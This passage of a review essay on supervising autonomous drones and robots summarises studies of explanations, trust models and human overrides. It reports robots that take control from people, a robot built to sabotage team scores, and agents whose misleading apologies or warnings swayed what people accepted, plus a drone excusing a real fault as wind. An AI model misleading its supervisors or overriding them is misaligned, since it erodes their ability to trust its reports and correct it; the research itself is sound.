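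Zhang (2022), in *Using explanations to improve subjective experience of control*, studied simulated search and rescue missions in which commands took effect only after a delay. Explanations improved situation awareness, particularly of what would happen next, but did not significantly affect people's sense of control. Participants generally preferred explanations of what would have happened under a different choice to explanations of the consequences alone. Supervisors need to anticipate events when their commands are delayed, so explanations may help them, but Zhang did not measure the quality of overrides.

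### Explanations that people like but do not need

*Mixed-Initiative Human-Robot Teaming under Suboptimality with Online Bayesian Adaptation* (Natarajan, Xue and colleagues, 2024) studied the reverse case, in which a robot could override a person. The person steered a simulated robot across a frozen lake with holes and slippery patches. The robot could refuse a move or take control and make a different one, with or without an explanation. Both the person and the robot sometimes misjudged which squares were slippery. In the first experiment, the researchers analysed ten rounds from each of 29 people.

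Every kind of intervention by the robot improved the score compared with no intervention, and taking control improved it most. Adding an explanation did not significantly improve the score, whether the robot refused a move or took control. Yet most people liked the robot best when it refused a move and explained why, and least when it took control. A supervisor's preference for an agent that explains itself is therefore weak evidence that the explanations improve decisions. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the task was too simple for explanations to help. The participants had also just been overruled by a machine, and they may use explanations differently from supervisors deciding whether to overrule one.

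A second experiment included a robot that tried to lower the team's score. All 22 people who ranked the three robots put this one last, but it still drove the average score below zero. People recognised the bad partner by the end, but they either did so too late or lacked the power to avoid the harm.

### How trust falls and recovers

Some researchers model trust as a running record of successes and failures. In the version that Bhat and Shi (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction*, used, the expected level of trust is

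trust = α / (α + β).

Each success increases α and each failure increases β, by amounts that vary from person to person. Suppose someone starts with α at 4 and β at 1, so trust is 0.8, and each success adds 1 to α while each failure adds 3 to β. One failure raises β to 4 and reduces trust to 0.5. It takes 12 successes in a row to bring trust back to 0.8. *Trust Calibration and Trust Respect* (Perkins, Rezaei Khavas and Robinette, 2021) cites a test of such a model on 39 people who worked with four simulated surveillance drones. The model's typical error was about 0.07.

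People sometimes regain their trust in an agent after it makes a mistake. Verhagen had 80 people search for victims with a software agent that warned them about rain. Its first warning was correct. Its second forecast was wrong, and anyone who followed it lost points. The agent explained its mistake and apologised, and its third warning was correct. In teams where the person and the agent worked separately, trust returned to its original level. It did not in teams where they could or had to act together, but trust in those teams corresponded more closely to how trustworthy the agent was.

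A full recovery of trust may be a bad sign, because the agent's record was worse at the last rating than at the first. It had been right the one time it was tested before the first rating, but only two times out of three by the last. Working closely with an agent may help people judge it, although a supervisor of many drones rarely works closely with any of them.

Agents can also influence trust with messages. Perkins and colleagues tested this in an online search game where, in each of ten rounds, the player had to accept or discard a robot's findings before seeing whether they would add or subtract points. One robot lost points in every round and another always gained them. From the end of the third round, the bad robot apologised and promised to do better, while the good robot warned that it would identify targets poorly in the next round.

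| Robot | Message | People accepting its findings before the first message | After it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always loses points | Apology and promise | 10 | 18 |
| Always gains points | Warning about its own accuracy | 23 | 13 |

Both messages were misleading, and both made decisions worse. In the fourth round, players lost 100 points if they accepted the bad robot's findings and gave up 300 if they discarded the good robot's, though they could still search that area later. After about two rounds, people ignored the messages. These are preliminary results from a simple game, but they show that a message can change what people accept even if it contains no information about the agent's next action. A supervisor who has to judge a single relay handover will not have two rounds to learn to ignore such messages.

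### Whether trust predicts overriding

How often people override an agent can change without a significant change in trust, so designers may not be able to improve overrides by calibrating trust alone. In Verhagen's fire simulation, seeing the consequences changed how often people overrode the robot but did not significantly change their trust in its competence or morals. McPherson and colleagues reduced unneeded overrides without a significant rise in trust, and the help requests that Jiang and colleagues tested improved exploration with no significant difference in trust.

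In other comparisons, lower trust did accompany more overrides. Verhagen's participants trusted the morals of the more independent robot less and took back more of the decisions it had assigned. Yet only 53 per cent noticed any difference between the robots, although one left 71 per cent of decisions to the human and the other left 19 per cent. A rating at the end of a mission may therefore reveal little about how well a supervisor understands an agent.

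People can also accept an action without trusting the agent that recommends it, because they would have chosen the same action themselves. Bhat and Shi model the chance that a person accepts a recommendation as

P(accept) = t + (1 − t) × a,

where t is the person's trust and a is the chance that they would choose that action anyway. With trust at only 0.42 and a at 0.5, the person accepts 71 per cent of recommendations. Low trust is thus compatible with few overrides. High trust doesn't prevent a particular override either, if the supervisor can see that the drone is about to hit a wall.

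A person's behaviour may also affect their trust in an agent. *My Actions Speak Louder Than Your Words* (2023) describes experiments in which a robot entered dangerous places first and then advised a person whether to wear protective gear. All participants received the same scripted sequence of right and wrong advice. Someone who followed a wrong all-clear died in the simulation, whereas someone who ignored it and put on the gear was safe. Two people could therefore have very different experiences with the same robot. Similarly, a supervisor who recalls every drone with a low battery never finds out which ones would have landed safely.

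### Disagreements about the price of risk

A supervisor and an agent can agree on every fact and still choose differently. Bhat and Shi studied this with 54 students in a simulated search for gunmen. At each of 40 sites, a drone reported the chance that a gunman was inside, and a software agent recommended whether to send in an armoured robot first. Sending in the robot took about 15 seconds, but a soldier who met a gunman without it lost health.

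Suppose one person considers an injury as bad as losing 100 seconds, and another considers it as bad as losing 30. The first should send the armoured robot when the chance of a gunman is above 15/100, or 15 per cent, and the second only when it is above 15/30, or 50 per cent. If the drone reports 30 per cent, they will disagree about whether to send the armoured robot, even though both believe the report. Explaining how the drone arrived at 30 per cent will not change either person's mind.

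The software could estimate how much weight each participant gave to health compared with time. It started with a range of possible weights and, after each choice the participant made, raised the probability of the weights that made that choice likely. In one version, the agent then used the person's estimated weights as its own. In another, the agent's weights were fixed, and it modeled the person as having the same ones. The researchers ran one experiment in which the agent started with typical preferences from earlier participants, who cared more about health, and another in which it started without them.

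| Average per mission | Typical preferences, fixed weights | Typical preferences, adopts the person's weights | No prior knowledge, fixed weights | No prior knowledge, adopts the person's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendations accepted, of 40 | 36.0 | 36.0 | 28.2 | 35.6 |
| Trust, from 0 to 1 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.65 |
| Workload score | 36.9 | 39.0 | 38.2 | 31.1 |
| Team performance | 61.5 | 55.8 | 45.9 | 51.6 |

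When the agent had no prior knowledge, adopting the person's weights significantly increased trust and acceptance and reduced workload. Adopting them made no significant difference to team performance in either experiment, even though the researchers scored performance by each person's own stated priorities. *Effect of Adapting to Human Preferences on Trust in Human-Robot Teaming* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2023) reports an earlier experiment with 12 students, in which trust and agreement were also higher when the agent adopted the person's weights.

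Many rejections in the second experiment therefore seem to have happened because people's priorities differed from the agent's, not because they doubted its competence. Different priorities are hard to tell from incompetence, because an agent that gives less weight to injuries will recommend going in unprotected more often, and each resulting injury will look to the person like a failure.

The same can happen above the canyon. With the three drones inside, suppose the supervisor and the relay agree on a 0.3 chance that staying is a mistake and on a loss of 150 from an unneeded recall. The relay's software sets the loss from a missed override at 100, so its threshold for a recall is 0.6 and it stays. The supervisor has no money for another drone and sets that loss at 400, which lowers the threshold to 150/550, or 0.27, and makes a recall the better choice. A message about battery charge and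 radio links will only confirm what they both believe. The relay would have to state how it weighs a lost drone against an interrupted search to expose the disagreement.

An agent could instead adopt the supervisor's weights, as in these experiments, but in a team mission the supervisor may not have the authority to set them. A nervous supervisor might teach the drones to abandon searches that the commander wants them to finish. Overrides are also ambiguous evidence of what the supervisor values. If the supervisor recalls the relay because of a suspected sensor fault, software that treats every override as a difference in priorities may infer that the supervisor places a high value on drones. The next relay would then leave early even with a sound battery. Asking the supervisor for the reason would prevent this mistake.

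Some disagreements are about who should decide. One of Verhagen's participants took a decision back from the robot because "an agent should not make highly sensitive decisions". Better evidence that the robot had chosen well would probably not have persuaded this person to let it decide.

### Explanations that lead people to accept mistakes

Critics worry that explanations may make a wrong action more acceptable. The apology in the experiment by Perkins and colleagues had this effect, and Verhagen notes that adding an explanation to an apology can strengthen its effect on trust. If a drone reports that a gust of wind caused its last error, it may regain the supervisor's trust even if the real cause was an unrepaired fault.

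More information can make people more complacent. In one US military experiment, access to an agent's reasoning made people less complacent, but adding information that they found ambiguous made them more complacent and worsened their performance. In a second experiment, where people knew more about their surroundings, the agent's reasoning had little effect on complacency.

Supporters of explanations reply that the content can be changed to help people find mistakes. One proposal is to show uncertainty, and Verhagen cites earlier studies in which confidence scores and similar information brought trust closer to reliability. In the earlier example of 100 actions with 20 mistakes, suppose the agents mark 25 actions as uncertain, including 15 of the mistakes. A supervisor who overrides only those 25 makes 10 unneeded overrides and misses five mistakes, for a total loss of 750, compared with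 1,000 for the supervisor without explanations. But if the marks were unrelated to the mistakes, the 25 would include only about five of them, and the loss would be about 2,000. Designers therefore need to test whether an agent's stated uncertainty rises when it is wrong.

A second proposal is that the agent should present alternatives without arguing for one. Mercado and colleagues' agent always offered two plans, and Verhagen's most useful explanation listed the good and bad consequences of both options. In Verhagen's interviews, participants who had seen the consequences often gave human control and responsibility as their reason for taking a decision back. Nobody who had received only basic information gave that reason. Seeing what could go wrong with either option seems to have reminded people that the choice was theirs.

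An agent's explanation can include facts that the supervisor can check against another source, like the ambulance's speed in Schneider and colleagues' explanations. A supervisor can compare one relay's battery reading with its takeoff time in a few seconds, but checking 250 vehicles takes much longer. Software can make that comparison for the whole team and show the supervisor both figures only when they disagree.
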